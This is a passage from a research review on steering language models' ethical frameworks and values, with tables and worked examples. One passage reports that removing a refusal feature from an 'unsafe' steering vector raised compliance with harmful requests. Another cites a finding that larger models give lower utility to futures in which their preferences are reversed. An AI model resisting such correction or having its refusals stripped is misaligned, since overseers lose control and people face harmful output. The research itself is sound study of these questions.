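Suppose both scores are 0.50 without steering. The Kantian vector changes them to 0.65 for Kantian reasoning and 0.60 for utilitarian, and the utilitarian vector changes them to 0.63 and 0.62. Each vector looks successful compared with no steering, since it raises its own score by at least 0.12. But the specificity is ½ (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02, so choosing one vector over the other makes almost no difference to the scores. Any effect that both vectors have equally on a score cancels, which is why a random vector can't serve as the comparison.

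Xu and Sun set 1/12, or half of one rubric point, as the smallest useful specificity. To conclude that a value was below this margin, they required the upper limit of its plausible range to be below it too, because failing to find a difference is not enough.

The table shows results for the averaged vectors at the stronger of the two doses in the main experiment, over 32 situations that include two later sets. The prompting figures use the same measure.

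| Model | Prompting with a definition | Steering vectors | Upper limit for steering | Pairs of vectors giving identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

On the first eight situations, prompting separated the frameworks by 0.75 to 1 point, whether the instruction only named the framework or also defined it. No vector from any of the three calculations reached the margin in the main experiment.

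In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and could falsify evidence. The unsteered OLMo chose to talk to the student, and its answer scored 0.83 on both frameworks. Instructing it to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. Steering with either vector produced almost word for word the unsteered answer, with the same scores.

That example also shows a weakness of the main experiment. At the stronger dose, the steering vector was still only a sixth to a half as long as the natural difference between the prompts, and in Qwen about 20% of the pairs returned the unsteered answer. Two vectors that do nothing are interchangeable, but stronger versions of them might not be. When Xu and Sun used the full natural length and twice that length, the specificity stayed small in most cases. But they used only eight situations, so several of those results were too uncertain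 to place on either side of the margin.

The scoring is also imperfect. A second language model's Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first's, at 0.22 to 0.34. The second model's scores still led to the same conclusion about every vector it checked, and identical answers can be recognized without a scorer.

### What the two vectors share

The vectors behave alike because they are mostly the same vector. Any two vectors can be split into a shared component s and a specific component d:

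s = ½ (v_K + v_U), d = ½ (v_K − v_U)

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. If v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1), then s = (4, 0) and d = (0, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.88, and the specific component makes up 1/17, or 6%, of the squared length of each. In the real models, the cosine was between 0.85 and 0.90, and the specific component made up 5% to 8% of the squared length.

Xu and Sun computed vectors for other instructions to find out what the shared component represents. The component aligned more closely with the vector for an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework than with the vector for a paragraph of unrelated text. Vectors for virtue ethics and two kinds of contract theory also shared it. At least at the last token, the model seems to strongly represent the instruction to justify something with a moral theory, but only weakly represent which theory to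 use.

Adding the shared component alone moved all three models towards Kantian reasoning, but random vectors of the same length also did this to some extent. The shared component had a clearly stronger effect than random vectors only in OLMo.

Xu and Sun repeated the procedure with optimistic and pessimistic tones to check that a steering vector could pass the test. These vectors had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5. The table compares the two pairs, with every vector at twice its natural length.

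| Model | Specificity, ethical frameworks | Specificity, tones | Prompting, tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The tone vectors passed in every model, and each moved the answers towards its own tone. The framework vectors passed only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it further. The strong framework vectors also damaged the text beyond Xu and Sun's limits in OLMo and Llama. Steering still changed tone much less than prompting did.

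Xu and Sun conclude that a vector controls whatever differed between the two sides of the contrast used to build it, and that its name may describe only a small part of that difference. An instruction to use a particular framework differs from a neutral one both in telling the model to apply a theory and in specifying which theory. The first difference is larger, so it dominates the vector, and averaging over more situations can't remove it.

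### Steering along the difference

One remedy is to remove the component that the framework vectors share and steer along the direction that separates them. At its natural length, the resulting vector produced about a tenth of the separation that prompting did, no more than a random vector as long as the original framework vectors. At up to four times its natural length, it produced between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's separation without too much damage to the text, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors. Stronger steering increased the separation only by making the answers incoherent or inaccurate.

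Better vectors still produced less separation than prompting did. For each situation, Xu and Sun took the difference between the model's activations under the two instructions. Steering with this difference recovered no more of prompting's separation than the average vector did. They also replaced the activation of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with the one it has under a framework instruction. This exactly reproduced the probabilities for the next word, but the answer that followed recovered at most a tenth of prompting's separation.

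This is probably because attention lets every later word draw on the instruction's own tokens. A copied last-token activation doesn't supply those tokens, so this result also counts against Clark's argument about last-token activations.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report more success with the same two ethical frameworks in three older models. They extracted one direction for each framework by looking for what distinguishes the two, and blocked some of the paths inside the network that lead towards the unwanted framework. Their main measure counts an answer as utilitarian or deontological if it mentions only that framework. Another compares the probabilities of the two frameworks' names after the words "From a".

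Both measures record which label the model uses, so an answer could switch labels while its reasoning stays much the same. Yuan and colleagues report supporting results from human evaluators, though. Xu and Sun tested a direction between the frameworks but not the blocked paths, so their result doesn't show whether the whole method works.

### Other contrasts that mix concepts

The same problem appears outside ethics. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, computed an "unsafe" vector by subtracting average activations on safe answers from those on the most unsafe ones. To see what it contained, they paired each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one and trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences. Some features steered the model towards hacking, explosives or disinformation. Others made it say that a request was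 illegal, or avoid giving the details.

Answers about dangerous subjects probably discuss the law more often than ordinary answers do, so the contrast included refusal as well as compliance. This would explain why the "unsafe" vector often failed to make models less safe. The vector left the score unchanged or lowered it in three of four settings on a benchmark that measures how fully a model answers harmful requests. Removing the refusal feature raised the score from 0.06 to 0.35 in one Qwen setting. Gains elsewhere were much smaller, from 0.01 to 0.08 at best.

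A vector's name can also be too broad. In that Qwen setting, the "unsafe" vector mostly made the model bring up cyberattacks. Its effect was more consistent across prompts than that of most of the mean-difference vectors, but a developer who used it to test for unsafe behaviour in general would mostly have been testing for cyberattacks.

Splitting a vector into features doesn't guarantee that each feature is a single concept. Suppose a model has separate directions a and b for two concepts. A method that only has to reconstruct activation differences could learn either a and b or a + b and a − b, since both pairs can reconstruct the same differences. Steering with a + b changes both concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves a general version of this result and notes that separating the concepts requires pairs of texts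 that vary one concept at a time. Two prompts that differ in one word may still vary several concepts, as "honest" and "dishonest" probably do.

Probes can have a similar problem. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five ethical frameworks in six models and found that the classifiers relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's question templates.

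Some concepts separate well from others. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) steers models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It promotes the experts that a concept's words usually pass through, then measures the effect on the words of all nine concepts in the study. The two concepts that steered most strongly mainly raised their own words, while the weaker ones also raised words for other concepts. The overlap between two concepts' expert paths did not predict this leakage, so measuring similarity inside the model can't replace checking its output.

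### Which label-free methods have this weakness

Xu and Sun built their vectors from two definitions and a neutral instruction, without preference labels. Any label-free method that contrasts a request for a trait with a plain request can therefore pick up the same kind of shared component. Vectors built by subtracting a dataset's average activation can too, since examples of a trait may differ from ordinary text in many other ways.

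Persona vectors use a stronger contrast, between a trait and its opposite. This cancels the general request to play a character but not the other differences between the two, so a vector for "evil" might also capture hostility or melodrama. The Assistant Axis uses an even broader contrast, because it subtracts the average of hundreds of characters from the model's normal manner. Neither has been compared with a rival vector. For many other behaviours, a researcher could use Ong and colleagues' side-effect ratings to compare a behaviour's rating under its own vector with its rating under a neighbouring behaviour's.

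Contrast-consistent search has failed a similar check as a way of reading a model, since its probes sometimes learned the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompts, instead of the answer. Those experiments did not include steering with the probes, so they do not show how the probes would affect a model's behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders and searches for unnamed behaviours don't start from a named contrast, so the risk of mislabelling comes later, when someone names a feature after the texts that activate it or a vector after reading a few outputs. The 800 coding vectors show that the output alone can't identify which direction the model itself uses. In the project on moral judgements in Llama, two fairness features with similar names had very different effects. A competing-target test would show whether a feature labelled "fairness" changes fairness more than one labelled "dignity" does.

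AntiPaSTO is the most important untested case, because Xu and Sun examined only fixed vectors and copied activations. They say that trained adapters might separate the frameworks where added vectors don't. AntiPaSTO also contrasts two opposite personas, so the effect of asking the model to adopt a persona should cancel out. But honesty and dishonesty differ in moral approval as well as in truthfulness, so an adapter could score well on honesty questions by making the model choose whatever sounds more virtuous. Clark's control questions about arithmetic and favourite colours wouldn't expose this, because they have little to do with virtue.

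A direct test would be to train one adapter on "honest" and "dishonest" and another on "kind" and "cruel", then score every answer for both honesty and kindness. If the kindness adapter raised honesty as much as the honesty adapter did, neither adapter's name would be accurate.

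## Whether steering can set a model's values

An edit that makes a model more honest in some answers may not make it value honesty. A value is a consistent tendency to favour one consideration over another when the two conflict, so anyone who claims to have changed a value needs to show a change across many such conflicts. The results also depend heavily on what they count as favouring a consideration.

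### Three ways to measure a value

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested models on posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one example, a close friend asks the poster for a large loan, and the poster, who has only recently got out of debt, refuses.

In the simplest test, the model must give a verdict that the author was at fault, not at fault or somewhere in between. A model that puts financial security first should excuse the refusal. Nobody has to interpret prose, and the probability of each verdict can reveal small changes. But a model that thinks friends shouldn't ask for such loans would also excuse the author. Clark's test of AntiPaSTO on DailyDilemmas has the same limitation, since each option represents several values. A fixed list of verdicts also can't show that the model would have suggested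 a smaller loan.

In another test, the model writes freely and a judge assesses how strongly the answer emphasises financial security. This detects changes too small to alter the model's verdict. But an answer could spend three paragraphs on the author's savings and still recommend lending the money. Judges also disagree about emphasis. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026), two language models compared the same pairs of answers and agreed only 59% of the time.

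A judge can also score the reasons in an answer, as Xu and Sun did for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. This can distinguish two models that excuse the author for different reasons. But the reasons a model gives may have played no part in its decision. For example, a model steered to sound like a utilitarian could add talk of total welfare to the advice it would have given anyway.

### Are there coherent values to steer?

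Researchers disagree about whether models have values that an edit could change. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models do. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards one letter.

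They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², chosen to predict the choices as well as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84% of the time. The formula can't fit a model that usually prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, because no three averages can be in that order.

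Random choices would form a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models formed one less than 1% of the time. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted those choices more accurately in larger models, and linear probes also predicted the utilities from the activations more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

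Some of the preferences were troubling. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that preference training gives models only shallow dispositions towards helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It compares these dispositions to moral rules of thumb, which people can follow without thinking through a conflict and which fail in unusual cases. An adversary can write a prompt that makes the dispositions conflict, for example by making a refusal look dishonest, and the model may then prioritize the wrong one. If this is right, a steering vector could strengthen one disposition without improving how the model handles unfamiliar conflicts.

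The two accounts are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked short questions in one format, while the argument for shallow dispositions concerns prompts designed to create a conflict. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still abandon that ranking under pressure. Even without adversarial prompts, models' answers did not always match their rankings. When asked open questions in the same study, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. A steering experiment should therefore check whether a change in answers to one kind of question carries over to others.

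Examples meant to teach a model a value can teach it a superficial feature instead. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed nine models up to 40 choices made by one user. The user always preferred options that paired one value with one style, such as avoiding harm in formal language, over options that paired another value with a different style, such as justice in informal language. The final question swapped the pairings, so the models had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. They predicted the value only 30% of the time, and more examples didn't help. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised this to 33%.

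A model that follows the style isn't strictly wrong, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. The benchmark also tests what models infer about a user, not what they favour themselves. But steering methods that learn from examples have the same problem, since a mean difference in activations includes any style that always accompanies the value.

### Steering one value without moving the others

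Pan and colleagues wanted a model to emphasize different things for different users. On nuclear power, an economist might want costs and benefits, while someone concerned with environmental justice might want to know who will live near the plant. They steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 200 climate questions towards one of four groups of values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations.

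Without using human preference labels, the researchers took candidate values from moral psychology and environmental ethics, and a language model marked which questions involved each. Each steering direction was the average difference between the model's activations with a persona that stressed the value and with a neutral prompt.

Another language model compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question, and said which put more emphasis on each of the four values. The target effect is the steered answers' win rate on the value that steering aimed at, and the spillover is their average win rate on the other three. Ties count as half a win, so both figures are 50% if steering does nothing. The study's main measure is

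net effect = target effect − spillover

Pan and colleagues report cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 between the directions, although their full table for this model ranges from 0.54 to 0.87. A single shared component accounted for over 70% of the variation among the four directions, and they interpret it as a general shift towards giving opinions. This component resembles the one that Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors share.

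Consider two directions with a cosine of 0.7, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.7, 0.714). Adding d₁ to an activation moves it by 1 along d₁, as intended, and by 0.7 along d₂. The Gram matrix G holds the dot product of every pair of directions, and its inverse gives the coefficients that remove the overlap:

G = [1, 0.7; 0.7, 1]
G⁻¹ = [1.96, −1.37; −1.37, 1.96]

The semicolons separate the rows. The request "all of the first value, none of the second" is w = (1, 0), and multiplying it by G⁻¹ gives the coefficients 1.96 and −1.37. The corrected steering vector is

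1.96 × (1, 0) − 1.37 × (0.7, 0.714) = (1.00, −0.98)

Its dot product is 1.00 with d₁ and 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 with d₂. It is the shortest vector with those dot products, but it is 1.4 times as long as d₁. If the cosine between d₁ and d₂ were 0.87, it would have to be twice as long as d₁.

Yuan and colleagues use a related calculation for their utilitarian and deontological directions. It finds the smallest change to an activation that makes its components along the two directions match the weights a user requested, so the size of the edit depends on the activation.

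The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model, in per cent for the two win rates and in percentage points for the net effect.

| Directions | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona difference, uncorrected | 55.2 | 49.4 | 5.9 |
| Persona difference, corrected | 56.8 | 42.9 | 14.0 |
| First principal component, uncorrected | 53.3 | 49.6 | 3.7 |
| First principal component, corrected | 57.5 | 49.5 | 7.8 |
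| Probe, uncorrected | 55.5 | 49.7 | 5.8 |

The correction more than doubled the net effect of the persona directions, mostly by reducing spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. The target effect rose by only 1.6 points and stayed close to the chance level of 50%. Even before the correction, the steered answers put no more emphasis on the other values than unsteered answers did, and the corrected vectors reduced that emphasis below its normal level. A user who wanted more about social justice and no other change would be better off without that reduction, but it raises the net effect.

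One pair of answers shows the trade-off. Without the correction, the model steered towards accuracy was asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and it mostly discussed savings and property value. With the correction, it suggested inspecting the attic, taking photographs and measuring the insulation's thermal resistance. The answer's rating for emphasis on accuracy rose from 3 to 5 out of 5, but its rating for emphasis on economics fell from 3 to 0, and a tenant might have wanted both arguments.

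Human raters' judgments were the reverse of the language model's. With the correction, they saw a stronger effect on the target value but no reduction in spillover to other values. On questions about the target value, they picked the steered answer over the unsteered one 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it, with ties counted as not picking it. On questions about other values, the rates were 14% and 12%. They rated only 240 comparisons, and Pan and colleagues excluded one of the five raters for disagreeing with everyone else.

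The effect also varied between values and models. With the correction, steering towards accuracy had a target effect of 65.0%, while steering towards obligations to future generations had a target effect of 48.8%, slightly worse than not steering. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correction raised the net effect of the persona directions only from 1.0 to 3.4.

The correction helped more when the researchers distinguished more values. With eight values, it raised the average net effect of steering from −3.5, meaning steering increased other values more than the target, to 9.0. But the correction could make steering worse when a request combined related values. When Pan and colleagues asked for equal emphasis on two values, technology/economics and future generations, corrected steering did slightly worse than uncorrected steering. The direction for social justice is close to both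 requested directions, so holding it at zero requires subtracting about twice that direction, which probably removes much of what the user asked for.

Prompting did at least as well as steering. Telling the model to emphasise the value had a net effect of 16.9, compared with 14.0 for corrected steering, a difference that could be due to chance. Three versions of the instruction scored between 12.6 and 29.2 on a subset of the questions, so the wording mattered. On another subset, adding steering at half strength to the simplest instruction scored 27.7, compared with 17.1 for the instruction alone and 12.9 for steering alone. Steering therefore seems most useful as an addition to a prompt. It also lets a user set numerical weights for several values, which an instruction can express only roughly, though the corrected vectors followed mixed requests less closely than prompts did.

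Ong and colleagues' side-effect ratings showed that low cosine similarities don't guarantee separate effects. The correction controls where the activation moves at one layer, but later layers can still turn a movement meant to change one value into a change in several.

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, reached a similar result by changing the examples instead of the algebra. They used 21 values that an organisation might want from an assistant, such as confidentiality and innovation. When they contrasted answers that followed all the relevant values with answers that broke them all, the vectors for different values had cosines of 0.91 to 0.94. They then contrasted answers to the same scenario under two prompts, one listing every relevant value and the other omitting one. They kept a pair only if a language model judged that the second answer no longer complied with the omitted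 value. This lowered the cosines to between 0.09 and 0.45.

The cleaner vectors still didn't give independent control. Steering with only the vectors for a scenario's own values produced full compliance less often than adding one vector averaged over all the values. Combining that average vector with a prompt worked best. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, answers complied with every relevant value in 69.6% of scenarios, compared with 67.4% for the prompt alone and 62.4% for steering alone. The training pairs were labeled using the language model's judgments of compliance, but nobody ranked the answers by preference.

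### Detecting a value and steering it

Pan and colleagues also trained a probe for each of their four values. The probes detected the values fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe directions were almost at right angles to the persona directions, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09, and steering along them had a net effect of about zero. In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering along the probe directions had a net effect of 5.8, almost the same as steering along uncorrected persona directions. The difference between detecting a value and steering it is therefore less clear-cut than Pan and colleagues suggest when they call probe directions "causally inert".

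The probes may steer badly because their labels recorded whether a question involved a value such as social justice, not how much weight the model gives that value. A model can recognise that a question about pollution near poor neighbourhoods involves justice without giving justice any particular weight in its answer. Adding the probe's direction might therefore make a question look as if it is about justice without making the model give justice more weight. Mazeika and colleagues trained their utility probes on the model's own choices, so those probes come closer to capturing a preference, but their accuracy doesn't establish that steering along their directions would change the choices.

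In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built vectors for five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each vector was the mean difference in activations between sentences that uphold the foundation and sentences that violate it. In one pair, a visitor to an animal shelter either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals. A probe choosing among the ten combinations of foundation and virtue or vice was right 65.6% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

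Sentences like these distinguish good behaviour from bad, but they don't involve a conflict between foundations. The vector for care may make a model kinder, but the sentences used to build it don't show what to do when being kind to a friend means being unfair to a stranger. Every pair also contrasts something admirable with something shameful, so the vectors might share a component for moral approval.

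Pan and colleagues also tried to find values without labels. They collected 6,637 questions on ten topics, from gun control to medical ethics, recorded the activation at each question's last token, and grouped the activations with a standard clustering algorithm. Two groups fitted best in every topic. The groups separated yes-or-no questions from open ones and narrow factual questions from broad ones, but did not separate one value from another. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, ranged from 0.09 to 0.26.

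The failure resembles those of other unsupervised methods, which find whatever varies most. Values seem to account for little of the variation among questions, so someone has to name them before a method can search for them. Different priorities might produce larger differences in a model's answers, so it may still be possible to find values there.

### Steering Schwartz's values

Several studies use the categories of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A later version divides them into 19. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism tend to go together and opposite values tend to conflict.

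Nie and colleagues compared three ways to reduce the weight a model gives to one of the ten values. The first was fine-tuning on survey answers. They wrote 594 statements expressing the values, asked the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each one motivated it, and trained it to rate the target value's statements 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest. This method used neither pairs of answers nor preference labels. The other two, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering with a mean difference, used pairs of a statement and an opposing version written by a language model.

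To test whether the changes went beyond surveys, they used the verdicts on Reddit posts. GPT-4o had marked the verdict that a person who cared more, or less, about the relevant value would give. The researchers measured how far each method moved the probabilities:

gain = Δp_low − Δp_high + 0.5 Δp_other

The terms are the changes in the probabilities of three verdicts: the one expected from someone who cares less about the value, the one expected from someone who cares more, and the remaining one. In the loan example, the first two are "at fault" and "not at fault". If lowering the value of security moves 10 percentage points of probability from "not at fault" to "at fault", the gain is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, or 20 points. When probability moves directly between these two verdicts, the shift is therefore about half the reported gain.

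Fine-tuning produced average gains of 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 points in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average changes were between −0.8 and 1.2 points for steering and between −3.6 and 1.1 for DPO. All three methods learned from the same statements, so the statements alone can't explain why fine-tuning carried over better. The steering vectors may have needed a different layer or strength.

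Even the fine-tuning didn't always move verdicts in the intended direction. All three models trained to give conformity a low rating did so on new survey questions, but their verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. Many statements about conformity described restraint, such as following an organisation's rules. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them to describe actions, all three models' verdicts moved the right way, by 2.0 to 3.6 points. The same survey rating can therefore affect behaviour differently depending on how the value is worded.

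Steering did better in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which measures emphasis instead of verdicts. They took 152 value profiles from a survey of Americans and had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two of the 19 values conflict. For each user and request, their system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the user, then applied them through a prompt, steering vectors or trained adapters.

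A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed every relevant value. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the average rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities, along with another model's rating of the answer's logic from 1 to 5. Language models wrote and labelled the pairs, which contain answers that do and don't express a value.

| Method | Learned from pairs? | Match to the user's values | Logical quality |
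|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | No | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Prompt with all 19 priorities | No | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Prompt with the relevant values | No | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Steering vectors | Yes | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Adapters trained with DPO | Yes | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Steering vectors and relevant-value prompt | Yes | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| DPO adapters and relevant-value prompt | Yes | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Steering alone nearly matched the best prompt, and combining them worked better than either alone, as Pan and colleagues and Mittal and colleagues also found. But the reasoning was weaker, at least according to the judge. When people rated some of the answers from the DPO adapters with the prompt, they gave them 3.9 for logic, while the judge gave them 3.4. The study didn't have people rate the steered answers.

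The match was generally poorest for users who put power, status or achievement first, perhaps because training had made the model cautious and considerate towards others. The ratings may overstate the changes readers would notice. When people compared ordinary answers with answers from the relevant-value prompt, their rating of the two chosen values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 out of 6.

Steering thus had almost no effect on verdicts in one study and a clear effect on emphasis in the other. One likely reason is that the studies measured different things. Another is that Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their vectors from answers to requests for advice and tested them on similar requests, while Nie and colleagues built theirs from survey statements and tested them on Reddit posts. Having the model in the emphasis study also choose between its two conflicting options would help to separate these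 explanations. Clark's results with small models on DailyDilemmas suggest that steering can change verdicts, though the adapter also changed many answers it should have left alone.

### With the vector on and with it off

The three climate and Schwartz studies measured the effect of steering on a single reply or verdict, and Pan and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens. Their results therefore don't show how long a steered value would last in an extended conversation.

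A vector added at every token doesn't weaken over a long conversation, but the conversation can change the activations the vector is added to. Lu and colleagues found that talking about emotional problems moved models away from their normal assistant character without any steering. A user who spends an hour describing a friend's debts might move a model towards benevolence more than a fixed security vector moves it back. Testing this would require giving the model the same conflict between these values early and late in a conversation, with other topics in between.

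When the operator stops adding the vector, the model returns to its original behaviour in new conversations. Within the same conversation, some of the effect may remain because the model can still read what it wrote while steered. If it has just argued that the author should protect their savings, that argument is still in its prompt.

Whether that temporary control is enough depends on the purpose. Pan and colleagues want to serve users with different priorities, so it helps that they can change the vector between requests. A developer who wants a model to put honesty first wherever people use it would need every copy to include the vector, and anyone with access to the model's internals could remove it. Clark's adapter has the same limitation, since setting its strength to zero restores the original model.

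Fine-tuning can make lasting changes to a model. Mazeika and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, and that the change carried over to new scenarios. They also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This finding comes from answers to hypothetical choices, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

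Anthropic's experiments with persona vectors showed that steering can also have a lasting effect if developers use it during training. But they measured traits in the models' answers, not which consideration a model favours when two conflict.
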